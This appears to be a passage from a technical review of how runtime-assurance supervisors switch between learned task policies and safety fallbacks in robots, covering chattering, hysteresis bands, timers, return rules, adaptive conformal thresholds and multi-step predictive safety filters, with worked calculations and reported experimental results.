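The two policies on the line are simple enough to test whether slow alternation can occur. De Priester and Sanfelice do not make this calculation. Suppose the policies take turns and each keeps control for *δ* seconds. The point then swings between −*a* and *a*. Starting from −*a*, policy 2 has to bring it to *a*, so

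*a* = 1 − (1 + *a*)*e*<sup>−δ</sup>, which gives *a* = tanh(*δ*/2).

The swing continues only if the error can make the point appear on the other side of zero at each end, so the error must be larger than *a*.

| Time each policy keeps control (s) | Swing to either side of zero |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 |
| 0.62 | 0.300 |
| 1.0 | 0.462 |

De Priester and Sanfelice used a maximum waiting time of 0.5 seconds and noise of 0.3. The swing is 0.245, so worst-case errors could keep the point alternating forever. The prediction does not prevent this, because near zero the policy in control becomes better and better compared with its rival. The model therefore predicts no reason to switch, and the supervisor waits the full half second.

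A waiting time of about 0.62 seconds would rule out the alternation. The supervisor can wrongly select policy 2 only if the point is above −0.3. After ln(1.3/0.7) = 0.62 seconds, policy 2 has brought the point to at least 0.3, where an error of 0.3 cannot make it appear negative. This assumes that the errors affect only the supervisor. If the policies also use the wrong readings, an attacker can slow the point down as well, and the waiting time must be about 0.92 seconds.

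All the runs that De Priester and Sanfelice plot for this supervisor reach a target, with and without noise. This is consistent with the calculation, in which a point that starts at zero moves to 0.39 in the first half second, beyond the reach of the noise. To trap the point, an attacker has to make the supervisor choose the wrong policy while the point is between 0.15 and 0.3 from zero, and then time each later error to match the timer.

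Their guideline is that the maximum waiting time should exceed the noise divided by the highest speed. If the highest speed is 1, the limit stated for the commands, this gives 0.3 seconds, which is too short. That is the shortest time in which the point could get away, and to guarantee that it does, the calculation must use the lowest speed. The point may also have to cross the whole range of the noise, from −0.3 to 0.3. Its speed as it crosses is at least 0.7, so 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 seconds is certainly enough if the policies have correct readings.

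They also advise setting *μ* above the largest relative change in value that noise can cause. A small *μ* would let the supervisor cut the waiting time short for an advantage that may not be real, but a large *μ* combined with a long maximum waiting time could keep it on a poor policy.

### A fixed timer that got trapped

The second example has four targets on a plane, with a policy for each. The reward has bumps that make some indirect routes better than direct ones, so the borders between the policies' regions are irregular and hard to draw by hand. De Priester and Sanfelice compared three supervisors, both without noise and with noise of 0.1 in each coordinate.

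The supervisor without a timer chattered and sometimes failed to reach any target. At least one run chattered even without noise. A supervisor with a fixed waiting time of 0.5 seconds reached a target from most starting points, but some runs became trapped between regions near (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). The supervisor that predicts its waiting time, with a maximum of 0.5 seconds and *μ* = 0.15, reached a target from every starting point tested.

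The trap looks like the slow alternation on the line. Two of the targets are at (−0.1, 1) and (−0.4, −0.9). If their policies alternate every half second, the state swings between about (−0.21, 0.28) and (−0.29, −0.18), close to the reported positions. De Priester and Sanfelice do not name the policies involved, so this is only a likely explanation. A timer that can run out early can break such a cycle, because it lets the supervisor switch partway through a turn when the model predicts that another policy is clearly better.

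The comparison supports the prediction step, but it does not show that every fixed timer fails. It included only one fixed waiting time, and a longer or shorter one might have avoided this cycle. Predicting the waiting time also requires a model of the system, which the fixed timer does not need.

### Memory in the switching signal

A third approach smooths the signal that triggers the switch. *RSCA* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Winnipeg, describes a system with a fast learned policy and a slow planner. The planner simulates many action sequences with five learned models of the environment. When the models' predictions of what will happen next differ, the system relies more on the planner.

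The gate between them is a number *α* from 0 to 1. At each step

*α*<sub>new</sub> = *β* *α*<sub>old</sub> + (1 − *β*) *σ*,

where *σ* is near 1 if the models disagree strongly and near 0 if they agree. With *β* = 0, the gate has no memory. With *β* = 0.9, one misleading reading can move *α* by at most 0.1. Li calls this hysteresis, although it has no separate thresholds for switching on and off. It is closer to the filters in the section on chattering, and it has the same drawback of a delay. After the disagreement ends, *α* takes seven steps to fall from 1 to below 0.5.

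Li tested the gate on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and raised gravity to make the task harder. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the gate changed mode an average of 25.1 times per episode without memory and once with *β* = 0.9.

That figure describes how steady the gate is, not how well the system copes with noise. The noise affected only the estimate of disagreement, and both controllers still used the true state. This matters because the noise had a standard deviation larger than 12 degrees (0.21 radians), the lean to either side at which the planner's reward treats the pole as fallen. Without memory, the number of changes also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 101.2 at low gravity, so a few very unstable episodes may account for much of the average.

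A steady gate does not guarantee a steady controller either. Li's algorithm picks the planner with probability *α* at every step. If *α* stays at 0.6, the mode never changes by Li's definition, but the controller in charge changes at nearly half the steps.

The 96% applies only to this CartPole test. In versions of CartPole with hidden speeds or camera images, and in partly masked versions of the video games Pong and Breakout, memory reduced mode changes by about three-quarters. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, Li instead measured how long the planner stayed active as the task became harder and then easier again. It stayed active longer on the way back, which produced a hysteresis loop with an area of 0.58 for Acrobot and 0.45 for Hopper, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in a later test that varied both the gate's memory and the amount of stored training data,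 the area was 0.06 or less in every condition, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the main results suggest.

Memory can also hurt performance. At the highest gravity, 20% of episodes failed with *β* = 0.9 because the planner took over too late, while none failed without memory. In the version with hidden speeds, memory raised the average score from 98 to 112 under noise, but lowered it from 172 to 158 when the task suddenly changed. Li recommends a *β* of at least 0.8 for noisy tasks and at most 0.3 for tasks with sharp changes.

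*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) isolates the effect of hysteresis more cleanly by testing the same trained policy with and without the hysteresis rule. Without it, the robot reversed its heading more often and its turning commands varied more. The basic ability to reach the goal still came from the learned policy, so the rule mainly made the motion smoother.

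### From two task policies to a fallback

Most of these experiments switch between task policies, any of which could reach a goal on its own. Li's planner is closer to a fallback because it takes over when the fast policy may be unreliable, but nobody has proved it safe.

The same noise rules for band width and timer length apply to a safety shield. At a critical point, running one policy for long enough solves the problem, because either policy leads the robot away from that point. But at the wall, the task policy brings the robot back every time the fallback has run, so the same timer can only slow the switching.

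A wrong choice is also more dangerous at the wall than between task policies, where holding the wrong one for half a second sends the vehicle on a detour. Suppose the robot's distance errors reach 0.3 metres and the supervisor uses a single threshold at 1 metre. An error can then give control to the task policy at a true distance of 0.7 metres, and a timer that keeps that policy in control for half a second lets the robot come within 0.2 metres of the wall. The timer should therefore delay the return from the fallback but never the switch to it.

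The convergence theorem does not apply here, since it requires every policy to reach a target on its own. The task policy's value must also include a penalty for collisions. Otherwise, a supervisor that compares values will not select a fallback that backs away from a wall, because that fallback earns little reward.

Hysteresis in the supervisor also cannot fix a critical point inside the task policy. A shield with a suitable fallback could prevent the DQN vehicle from crashing, but the vehicle might keep returning to the same spot in front of the obstacle. To avoid this, either the task policy needs its own memory of which side it has chosen, or the fallback must take the vehicle around one side and keep control until the way to the goal is clear.

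## When should the fallback hand control back?

A fallback that steers round an obstacle should keep control until the way is clear, and the supervisor needs a precise rule for deciding when it is. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of design. An unlatched supervisor releases the fallback as soon as the condition that triggered it ends, as happens with the robot's single threshold. A latched supervisor waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time under the fallback, a particular configuration of the machine, or a human operator's decision. The strictest latched supervisor never hands control back automatically.

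### No automatic return

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, the original Simplex designs disabled the task policy after its first unrecoverable command and left it off until someone re-enabled it by hand. A command is unrecoverable if it would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the fallback cannot guarantee safety. Such a supervisor switches at most once per run, so it cannot chatter.

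At the wall, the fallback would take over after 2 seconds and keep backing away. Ten seconds later the robot would be 21 metres from the wall and would have made no further progress along it. A latched fallback therefore needs a sensible place to end up, such as a parked position.

How much a system loses by latching depends on how much of the task the fallback can do. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural controller and a conventional fallback that both regulate the voltage of a solar inverter on a small local power network. With only the solar unit on the network, the neural controller brought the voltage into tolerance in 68 milliseconds on average, and the fallback took 102. Latching would therefore lose little performance there, but in the wall example it would prevent the system from doing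 the task at all.

Latching also makes false alarms more serious. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, a reading was wrong by at least three standard deviations in the dangerous direction about once every 37 seconds. Such an error ends the mission under latching, whereas with a hysteresis band it causes one needless intervention.

### Room for several steps

Phan and colleagues return control automatically, under a condition stricter than "the danger is over". One version simulates the task policy for a number of steps and returns control if the fallback would not have to intervene. The other requires a minimum distance from the states where the fallback takes over. (The printed formula uses the largest distance to those states, but the smallest is evidently what they mean.)

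They tested the distance rule on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, which had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover brakes at up to 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. With a required clearance of 0.2 metres and a sensor allowance of 0.01, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring a full-speed rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. To return control, the supervisor requires enough extra room for five steps of 0.1 seconds at full speed:

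5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 metres.

The task policy then keeps control for at least half a second, even if it drives straight at an obstacle. The rule assumes that obstacles stand still and that the distance readings are accurate.

The return condition can keep the fallback in control too long. The rover is 0.2 metres wide and needs 0.81 metres of clearance on every side before the task policy can take over again, so this cannot happen in a corridor narrower than 1.82 metres. Yet the task policy may drive at full speed through a corridor just over 1.02 metres wide as long as the fallback never intervenes. If it does intervene there, it has to get the rover out of the corridor before handing back control, and it picks its headings at random.

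The results suggest that some interventions were long. The fallback acted in 456 of 10,000 runs and had control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 156 steps per affected run. An average run lasted only 139 steps when the task policy drove alone.

Damare and colleagues build a similar rule from a barrier function *h*. If *η* is the time step, *m* is a chosen number of steps and *h*′ is the rate of change of *h*, the supervisor returns control when both of these conditions hold:

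- *h* ≥ *mη*|*h*′|, so *h* would stay nonnegative for *m* steps even if it fell at its present speed;
- every state variable is far enough inside its operating limits that no command could take it past them within *m* steps.

For the robot, let *h* = *d* − 1, *η* = 0.05 seconds and *m* = 5. Under the fallback, *h* rises at 2 metres per second, so the barrier condition holds from *d* = 1.5 metres. This gives the half-metre band from earlier, and the task policy keeps control for ten steps, twice as many as the designer asked for.

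The condition does not guarantee the extra time, because it uses the speed under the fallback to predict what will happen under the task policy. If the task policy approached the wall at 4 metres per second, it would cross the half metre in two and a half steps. A fallback that only stops the robot does even worse, because its rate is zero. The barrier condition then holds at once, control returns at the line, and the supervisor chatters. If the designer lists the 1-metre distance as a limit, the condition on operating limits prevents this by requiring the robot to be at least 1.25 metres from the wall before control returns. But a stopped robot never reaches that distance, so the fallback stays in control permanently.

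Damare and colleagues call their rule a heuristic. They could guarantee *m* steps by using the fastest possible change in *h* anywhere in the operating range, but they expect this to keep the fallback in control longer than necessary. Wintz and Sanfelice's rate threshold also avoids the mismatch, by calculating the rate under the task policy.

In a test of the takeover rule, a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage toward a limit of 0.4944 kilovolts. The fallback took over at 0.4921 kilovolts on average, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. The trained neural controller never triggered the fallback in the runs that compared the two controllers' performance, so those runs did not test the return rule.

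Both groups state that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because every new command must still pass the takeover test. This is true if the fallback acts within one step, but not for the earlier robot with slow wheels and a poor sensor.

### Safe for *T* seconds

A timed rule returns control once the risk has been acceptable for *T* seconds without interruption. It needs only a clock and the existing risk test. In the wall example, the robot's distance from the wall rises above 1 metre as soon as the fallback starts, so the fallback runs for *T* seconds and takes the robot to 1 + 2*T* metres. The task policy then takes 2*T* seconds to bring it back to 1 metre.

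With *T* = 0.25 seconds, the robot moves exactly as it does with a half-metre band and switches 2.7 times a second. Doubling *T* halves the switching rate. Like a wider band, a longer timer doesn't change the task policy's share of the time or the average speed along the wall, and it doesn't free a robot whose goal is behind the wall.

The timer and the band behave differently when the fallback does not move as expected:

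| Situation | Fallback's turn with return at 1.5 m | Task policy's next turn | Fallback's turn with return after 0.25 s | Task policy's next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fallback moves at 2 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s |
| fallback moves at 0.2 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s | 0.05 s |
| robot can get no farther than 1.3 m | never ends | none | 0.25 s | 0.3 s |

Unlike the distance rule, a timer always runs out as long as the risk stays acceptable, but the robot may have barely moved by then. A designer can combine the two by requiring both a minimum time and a distance just large enough to cover the sensor error.

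Requiring several good readings in a row also filters out noise. When the robot with 30-centimetre sensor errors was 0.9 metres from the wall, a third of its readings were wrongly above 1 metre. If the supervisor requires five readings above 1 metre in a row, the chance that the next five all meet that condition is 1 in 243, assuming the errors are independent. The requirement doesn't filter out a constant error that pushes every reading above 1 metre.

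*LeCompass* (2026) uses a rule of this type for a robot that picks up and carries an object. After three consecutive observations without contact, the system treats the object as lost and goes back to pick it up again. It resumes carrying only after twelve observations confirm the new grip. The longer test for resuming makes sense because a premature return would waste the recovery. The system allows only one automatic recovery attempt, and a failure after that latches it in a permanent stop state.

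### Does the task still get finished?

Limiting the number of returns helps to prove that a run ends. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) studies behavior trees, which choose among controllers based on each one's reported status (running, success or failure). Its convergence proof allows the system to return to a controller it has already used, which earlier proofs did not allow.

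One approach assumes that each controller has a domain of attraction. Under that controller, a system that starts in this region stays there and reaches the controller's own goal in finite time. The region may be empty, which allows for neural networks with no guarantee. The regions form a graph that shows which can follow which, and merging all the regions in each cycle into one node leaves a graph with no cycles. If the system leaves every node except the final goals in finite time, it must reach one of those goals.

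For a merged node, the designer has to show separately that the cycle ends. Sprague and Ögren give the example of a robot lawnmower that keeps returning to recharge but eventually finishes the lawn. They also apply the result to designs that add a learned controller to an existing tree.

This argument applies to a timed return if the timer is treated as part of the state, because the tree selects its controller from the state alone. The wait is finite, so it cannot hold the system in one node forever. If the robot has to reach a door 10 metres along the wall, it arrives after 15 seconds of cycling at its usual average speed, whatever *T* is. If the goal is behind the wall, no cycle brings the robot closer, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

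Limiting the number of returns makes the number of switches finite in the second case too. After three returns, for instance, the supervisor could hand over permanently to a controller that drives round the wall. But this last controller must be able to reach the goal by itself. A fallback that only backs away would end the switching without finishing the task.

### Returning to the same policy

A return rule can also fail if the task policy repeats the mistake that triggered the fallback. Phan and colleagues address this by retraining the policy while the fallback is in control. At each step, the supervisor simulates what the task policy's command would have done and uses the outcome as a training example, with a large penalty for unrecoverable commands.

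After about 71,000 retraining updates, the rover's policy proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, down from 100, and 970 runs reached the target, up from 865. Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less. In a second test, a deliberately undertrained policy controlled an artificial pancreas, and the fallback switched off the insulin pump. The fallback acted in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Retraining reduces switching because the policy proposes fewer commands that trigger the fallback. However, the rover's obstacles were the same in training and testing, so its large improvement may not carry over to a new place.

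An unchanged policy sometimes succeeds on a second try. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) moves a robot arm back toward an earlier position when a detector predicts failure, then lets the same learned policy resume. On a set of long simulated tasks, this reduced failure rates by 19% to 48%. In a test with one small model, the detector triggered in half the episodes, and success rose only from 61% to 66%. The second attempt may differ because the arm returns only approximately, the scene has changed, or the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The experiments do not separate these causes. The robot at the wall would not act differently on a second attempt, because its policy always gives the same velocity.

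*RESCUE* (2026) restarted failed runs of learned arm policies from saved moments and compared letting the policy continue with running a scripted recovery. In 61 failures replayed without added noise, continuing never succeeded, while the scripted recovery gave usable restart points in 31. With two weakened versions of the same policy, however, intervening did worse than continuing. For one version, 43 of 51 failures had a usable restart point with intervention, compared with 50 without it. For the other, 41 of 87 had one with intervention, compared with 51 without it.

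### A deadline for recovery

If a task policy can recover without help, an early and permanent takeover is a mistake. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found this problem in a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller adapts to faulty actuators. Within the range of faults seen in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength, but a latching shield could still suppress the controller. This makes sense because a controller has to observe a fault's effect before correcting for it, and until then it looks like it is failing.

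Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline. Before it engages, the shield accounts for the controller's adaptation, and it still catches cases where recovery does not happen. The deadline is based on split conformal prediction, which uses past results to calculate a bound for the next one.

In the method's standard form, an engineer would record how long the controller takes to recover in 99 test runs and sort the times. If the 95th shortest is 12 seconds, a new recovery has at least a 95% chance of taking 12 seconds or less. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of recovery times, but the new run has to be exchangeable with the test runs, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of faults. A shield that waits 12 seconds would interrupt at most 5% of successful recoveries, on average.

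Shojaei reports that the controller remained 94.5% autonomous with this shield. But the bound depends on the faults being familiar. For faults beyond the original training range, even a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time, and recovery times from easier faults would not reliably predict recovery in such cases.

A deadline also requires extra clearance, because the robot keeps moving while the supervisor waits. If the robot approaches the wall at 1 metre per second and its task policy needs up to half a second to turn away, the supervisor has to start the timer at 1.5 metres so that the fallback can still take over at 1 metre.

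A time limit can also be based on a proof rather than on statistics. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automate proofs that a system returns to a lower level of risk within a given time, and that the supervisor samples often enough. Such a proof covers every run of the model, including rare ones, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. A conformal deadline needs no model of the recovery, but it allows a known share of errors.

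### A threshold that moves

The rules so far use fixed numbers. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* changes the switching threshold during the run to allow for the errors of a learned safety estimate. The task policy acts only if the estimated safety of its command is at least

*q* + *γε* + (1 − *γ*)*l*,

where *l* is the current margin to failure, *ε* is a small buffer and *γ* is a constant just below 1. The allowance *q* comes from the network's past overestimates of safety. With a working error rate *a* of 0.1, for example, *q* is large enough to cover 90% of them.

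After each step the supervisor checks whether the latest overestimate was larger than *q*, and updates the working rate:

*a*<sub>new</sub> = *a* + *λ*(*α* − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if it was larger and 0 otherwise. In the car experiment, the target rate *α* was 0.2 and the step size *λ* was 0.05. A miss therefore lowers *a* by 0.04, which raises the threshold, and a step without a miss raises *a* by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

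The long-run share of misses is guaranteed to approach *α*. If *a* starts at 0.2, the share after *N* steps is within 17/*N* of the target, or about 3 percentage points after 600 steps. This is a weak form of safety, because at 20 readings a second, a rate of 0.2 allows four misses a second, and they could all come in a row at the worst moment. The update also treats a large miss like a small one. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that takes costs into account.

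In the experiments, a simulated car used camera images to drive to a series of goals. The first environment had two obstacles and runs of about 600 steps. The second was harder, with movable obstacles and runs of 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Supervisor | Unsafe steps per run | Steps under fallback | Goals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two obstacles, familiar dynamics | fixed threshold | 1.2 | 10.2 | 5 |
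| two obstacles, familiar dynamics | moving threshold | 0.0 | 22.3 | 5 |
| two obstacles, random speed and steering | fixed threshold | 3.4 | 18.2 | 5 |
| two obstacles, random speed and steering | moving threshold | 2.4 | 25.7 | 5 |
| movable obstacles | none | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| movable obstacles | fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| movable obstacles | moving threshold (*α* = 0.2) | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |

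Unsafe steps fell sharply, from 140 to 36, without reducing the number of goals reached. But the learned safety value determines which steps count as unsafe, so the method was evaluated with the same network whose errors motivated it. In the harder environment, the car also reached about four-fifths fewer goals with either supervisor than with none, although the fallback had control for less than half of the steps.

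The moving threshold can cause chattering. When *a* falls to about zero, the supervisor sets the threshold *q* to infinity, which forces a switch to the fallback whatever the state. No miss can occur while *q* is infinite, so *a* rises. Suppose 500 past errors are in memory and *a* is 0.01. A miss lowers *a* to −0.03, and the fallback then has control for four steps, while *a* is −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 and 0. When *a* reaches 0.01, *q* is finite again and the task policy can return. If its next command is another miss, the cycle repeats every five steps, even if the car's true safety has not changed.

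This is a worst case, because a miss at *a* = 0.01 should be rare unless conditions are getting steadily worse. But forced switches did occur in a plotted run. The experiments counted steps under the fallback, not switches, so the 424 steps could have been a few long interventions or hundreds of short ones.

The threshold rises four times as fast as it falls, which helps somewhat. But there is only one threshold at any moment, so nothing guarantees more than one step between switches. A designer could keep the moving threshold for the takeover and require a fixed extra margin, or a minimum time, for the return. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) has a comparable waiting period in a filter for adaptive cruise control. After an upward crossing of a limit, the filter stops narrowing its set of candidate commands for 20 steps. The paper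 uses this period to steady the choice of commands, but it would also work for a handover between controllers.

### Letting an optimizer decide

Instead of writing a return rule by hand, a designer can search for the supervisor that uses the task policy as much as possible. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give the supervisor a reward of 1 for each step under the task policy and a penalty for entering an unsafe state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor *γ* per step. The penalty is

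1/(*γ*<sup>n</sup>(1 − *γ*)),

where *n* is the number of states, or in practice the maximum length of a run. With *γ* = 0.995 and runs of 150 steps, it is about 424. All possible rewards together are worth at most 200, and even at the end of a run the discounted penalty is at least that large. An optimal supervisor therefore never accepts a violation if a safe alternative exists.

In simulations of vehicles that follow a leader, the learned supervisor stayed safe in every scenario tested and often used the task policy over 50% more than supervisors that predict the reachable states. In two of the five scenarios, however, one of those supervisors used the task policy more. The proof covers only an optimal supervisor, so the researchers had to test the trained networks and select safe ones.

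Using the task policy as much as possible can also mean giving up the fallback's protection. In one of the paper's examples, the task policy moves the system to a state from which the fallback would fail, then moves it safely back. An ordinary Simplex supervisor forbids this, but the optimal one allows it forever. This is safe only while the task policy behaves exactly as it did during design, which is a risky assumption if the policy is a network that someone may retrain.

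Neither this reward nor the alternative they tested, which rewards staying in a target region behind the leader, penalizes switching. At the wall, a supervisor that switches 67 times a second therefore gets the same long-run reward as one that switches 2.7 times a second, since both use the task policy for the same share of the time. Their theorem also shows that an optimal supervisor can choose from the current state alone, without memory. Such a supervisor cannot have a hysteresis band unless the state includes which policy is in control.

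*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) optimizes only the time of the switch to a certified recovery mode. This requires an accurate model of only the recovery mode, but it addresses when the fallback should take over more than when it should hand control back.

Adding a charge to Miller and colleagues' reward would change the result. Suppose each switch costs as much as *c* seconds of task control. A band of width *H* has two switches per cycle of 1.5*H* seconds, so the average reward per second is

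2/3 − 4*c*/(3*H*).

With *c* = 0.05, this is 0 for a 0.1-metre band, 0.53 for half a metre and 0.60 for a full metre. A wider band is always better because nothing yet penalizes distance from the wall. If each metre of extra average distance subtracts *k* per second, the best width is √(8*c*/(3*k*)). For *k* = 0.5 it is 0.52 metres, close to the band chosen by hand. To learn such a supervisor, the designer would have to include in the state which policy is in control. The theorem also requires nonnegative rewards, so the designer would have to replace the switching penalty with a bonus for every step without a switch.

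## Can looking ahead prevent repeated interventions?

Penalizing each switch during training teaches a supervisor to avoid needless handovers. A shield can also avoid them at run time by simulating the next few moments and choosing commands that will need less correction later. Many shields simulate the future only to check that the robot can stay safe, then pick the safe command closest to the task policy's current command.

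### The smallest correction now

Suppose the robot has inertia and rolls toward the wall at 1 metre per second. The task policy commands zero acceleration to keep that speed. The shield has to stop the robot at the 1-metre line and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared.

A shield that minimizes only its current correction does nothing until the robot is 25 centimetres from the line, then brakes fully for half a second. If it braked at 0.5 metres per second squared instead, it would have to start 1 metre before the line and brake for 2 seconds. The correction would be a quarter as strong and last four times as long, so the squared correction, added up over time, would fall from 2 to 0.5.

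Once the robot has stopped, the task policy commands it to move forward again. If the robot is a few centimetres short of the line, it can still recover after a brief forward movement, so the smallest correction is zero. The shield therefore allows the command, then has to brake hard a moment later. If braking moves the robot back a little, the cycle can repeat indefinitely. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that minimizing each correction separately does not necessarily minimize their total.

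### A backup plan at every step

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter, which accepts a command only if it can find a complete escape plan to go with it. The filter repeats four steps:

1. The task policy proposes a command *u*<sub>task</sub>.
2. An optimizer searches for *N* commands, *u*<sub>0</sub> to *u*<sub>N−1</sub>, that keep the state within its limits according to a model. They must also bring it to a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep it safe from then on.
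3. Among these plans, the optimizer picks the one that minimizes ‖*u*<sub>task</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>‖, the size of the first correction.
4. The machine carries out *u*<sub>0</sub> only, and the filter starts again.

If the optimizer finds no plan, the machine finishes the last successful plan, and the terminal controller then takes over. When the model is uncertain, the filter plans within tighter limits so that the real state stays within the true limits with a chosen probability.

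The filter plans *N* steps ahead for safety, but its objective penalizes only the difference between *u*<sub>0</sub> and the task policy's command. Later commands in the plan can differ by any amount without penalty, so the objective doesn't favor braking early.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, from 2023, changes only this objective. It adds up the corrections over the next *M* steps:

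∑ *w*(*j*) ‖π(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − *u*<sub>j</sub>‖², for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1,

where π(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is the command the task policy would give *j* steps from now and *w*(*j*) is a weight. In the experiments the weight was 0.85<sup>j</sup>, so the tenth correction counted for about a quarter as much as the first. With *M* = 1, the formula reduces to the original one.

The change does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the limits and the terminal set stay the same. If a plan exists now, we can make one for the next step by dropping the command just used and adding one from the terminal controller at the end.

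The filter predicts the task policy's commands by running the policy on the model for *M* steps without corrections. The prediction is approximate because it leaves out the policy's response to corrections. In the braking example, the simulated robot keeps its speed, so the predicted policy keeps commanding zero acceleration, but the real policy commands acceleration as soon as the shield slows the robot.

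### Measuring chattering

Earlier work had described the chattering of safety filters only in words, so the same paper proposes four measures:

- the magnitude of corrections, which is the square root of the sum of all squared corrections;
- the number of corrections, which is the number of time steps with a correction larger than a set fraction of the final command (10% in the experiments);
- the maximum correction;
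- the input-rate norm, which divides each change of command by the length of a time step, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

The input-rate norm is less sensitive to switching than total variation is. When the robot at the wall went from 13 switches a second to 2.7, all of the same size, the total variation fell by a factor of five. The norm would fall only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The norm also depends on the time step and the length of the run, so values from different experiments are not comparable.

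### The quadrotor flights

The main experiment used a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. Its task policy, a conventional linear controller rather than a learned one, had to fly it back and forth along a line, 1.5 metres to either side of the center, once every 10 seconds. The filter had to keep the quadrotor within 0.75 metres of the center and below 0.5 metres per second, so the task policy was bound to reach both limits.

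The filter ran 25 times a second and planned 10 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. Each version flew five times, for 497 steps per flight, and the table gives averages.

| Filter | Input-rate norm (m/s) | Magnitude of corrections (m) | Maximum correction (m) | Steps with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| one step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| one step, with a penalty on changes of command | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
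| *M* = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| *M* = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| *M* = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

With *M* = 10, the quadrotor's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6, and the input-rate norm fell by 80%. The filter corrected the command on 39% of the steps, compared with 15% for the one-step filter. As in the braking example, the corrections lasted longer but were gentler.

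The number of corrections is a poor measure of repeated intervention because it counts steps, and the paper does not report how many separate interventions those steps belonged to. The large reduction in oscillation is better evidence, although it comes from five flights of one simple task.

Penalizing changes of command is the more obvious remedy, but the penalty applies even where no intervention is needed. When the researchers gave a simulated cart a fast but safe path, the filter with this penalty pulled the cart off the path, while the one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene.

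### Learned policies on a cart-pole

The learned policies were tested in simulation, where a cart with a pole hinged on top had to follow a moving target while keeping the pole within 9.2 degrees of vertical. The task policies were a linear controller and two neural networks, one trained with PPO and the other with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning method. The researchers tested each policy from ten starting states, choosing states from which the policy alone broke the limits at least five times and the one-step filter could prevent these violations.

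Compared with the one-step filter, the multi-step filter reduced the input-rate norm by up to 73%, the magnitude of corrections by up to 25% and the maximum correction by up to 52%, depending on the policy and horizon. The model was very accurate here, so model error did not cause the one-step filter's chattering.

Computing time rose by about 7% for *M* = 2, 22% for *M* = 5 and 60% for *M* = 10. The penalty on changes of command added 45%.

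### Learning what a correction will cost later

A longer horizon takes more computing, so Autenrieb and colleagues replace it with a learned estimate. In November 2026 they trained a neural network *W* to predict the total squared correction that a state will still need if the shield acts as well as possible from then on. For each candidate command, their filter computes

(squared correction now) + *W*(next state) − *W*(current state).

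If *W* is exact, this sum is zero for the best command, and for any other command it measures the extra correction that command will cause in the long run. The filter gives priority to commands that keep the sum below a tolerance, so it can brake early even when the task policy's current command is safe.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly past two spherical obstacles. Across 100 starting states not used in training, the mean total correction was about 50% lower than with an ordinary barrier-function filter. Three separately trained networks gave consistent results, and the method needed less computation at run time than the predictive filter it was compared with. A poor estimate cannot make the system unsafe, because the filter may exceed the tolerance but may never violate the barrier condition. The 50% reduction is in the total size of the corrections, so it does not show how often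 the filter intervened.

The task policy can also learn to look ahead. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained PPO policies with the filter running and subtracted each squared correction from the reward. On a simulated quadrotor flying a figure of eight, the input-rate norm was 16.4 for a policy trained without the filter or any penalty, and 3.0 for one trained with the filter and the heaviest penalty. All the policies ran with a multi-step filter (*M* = 2) during the test.

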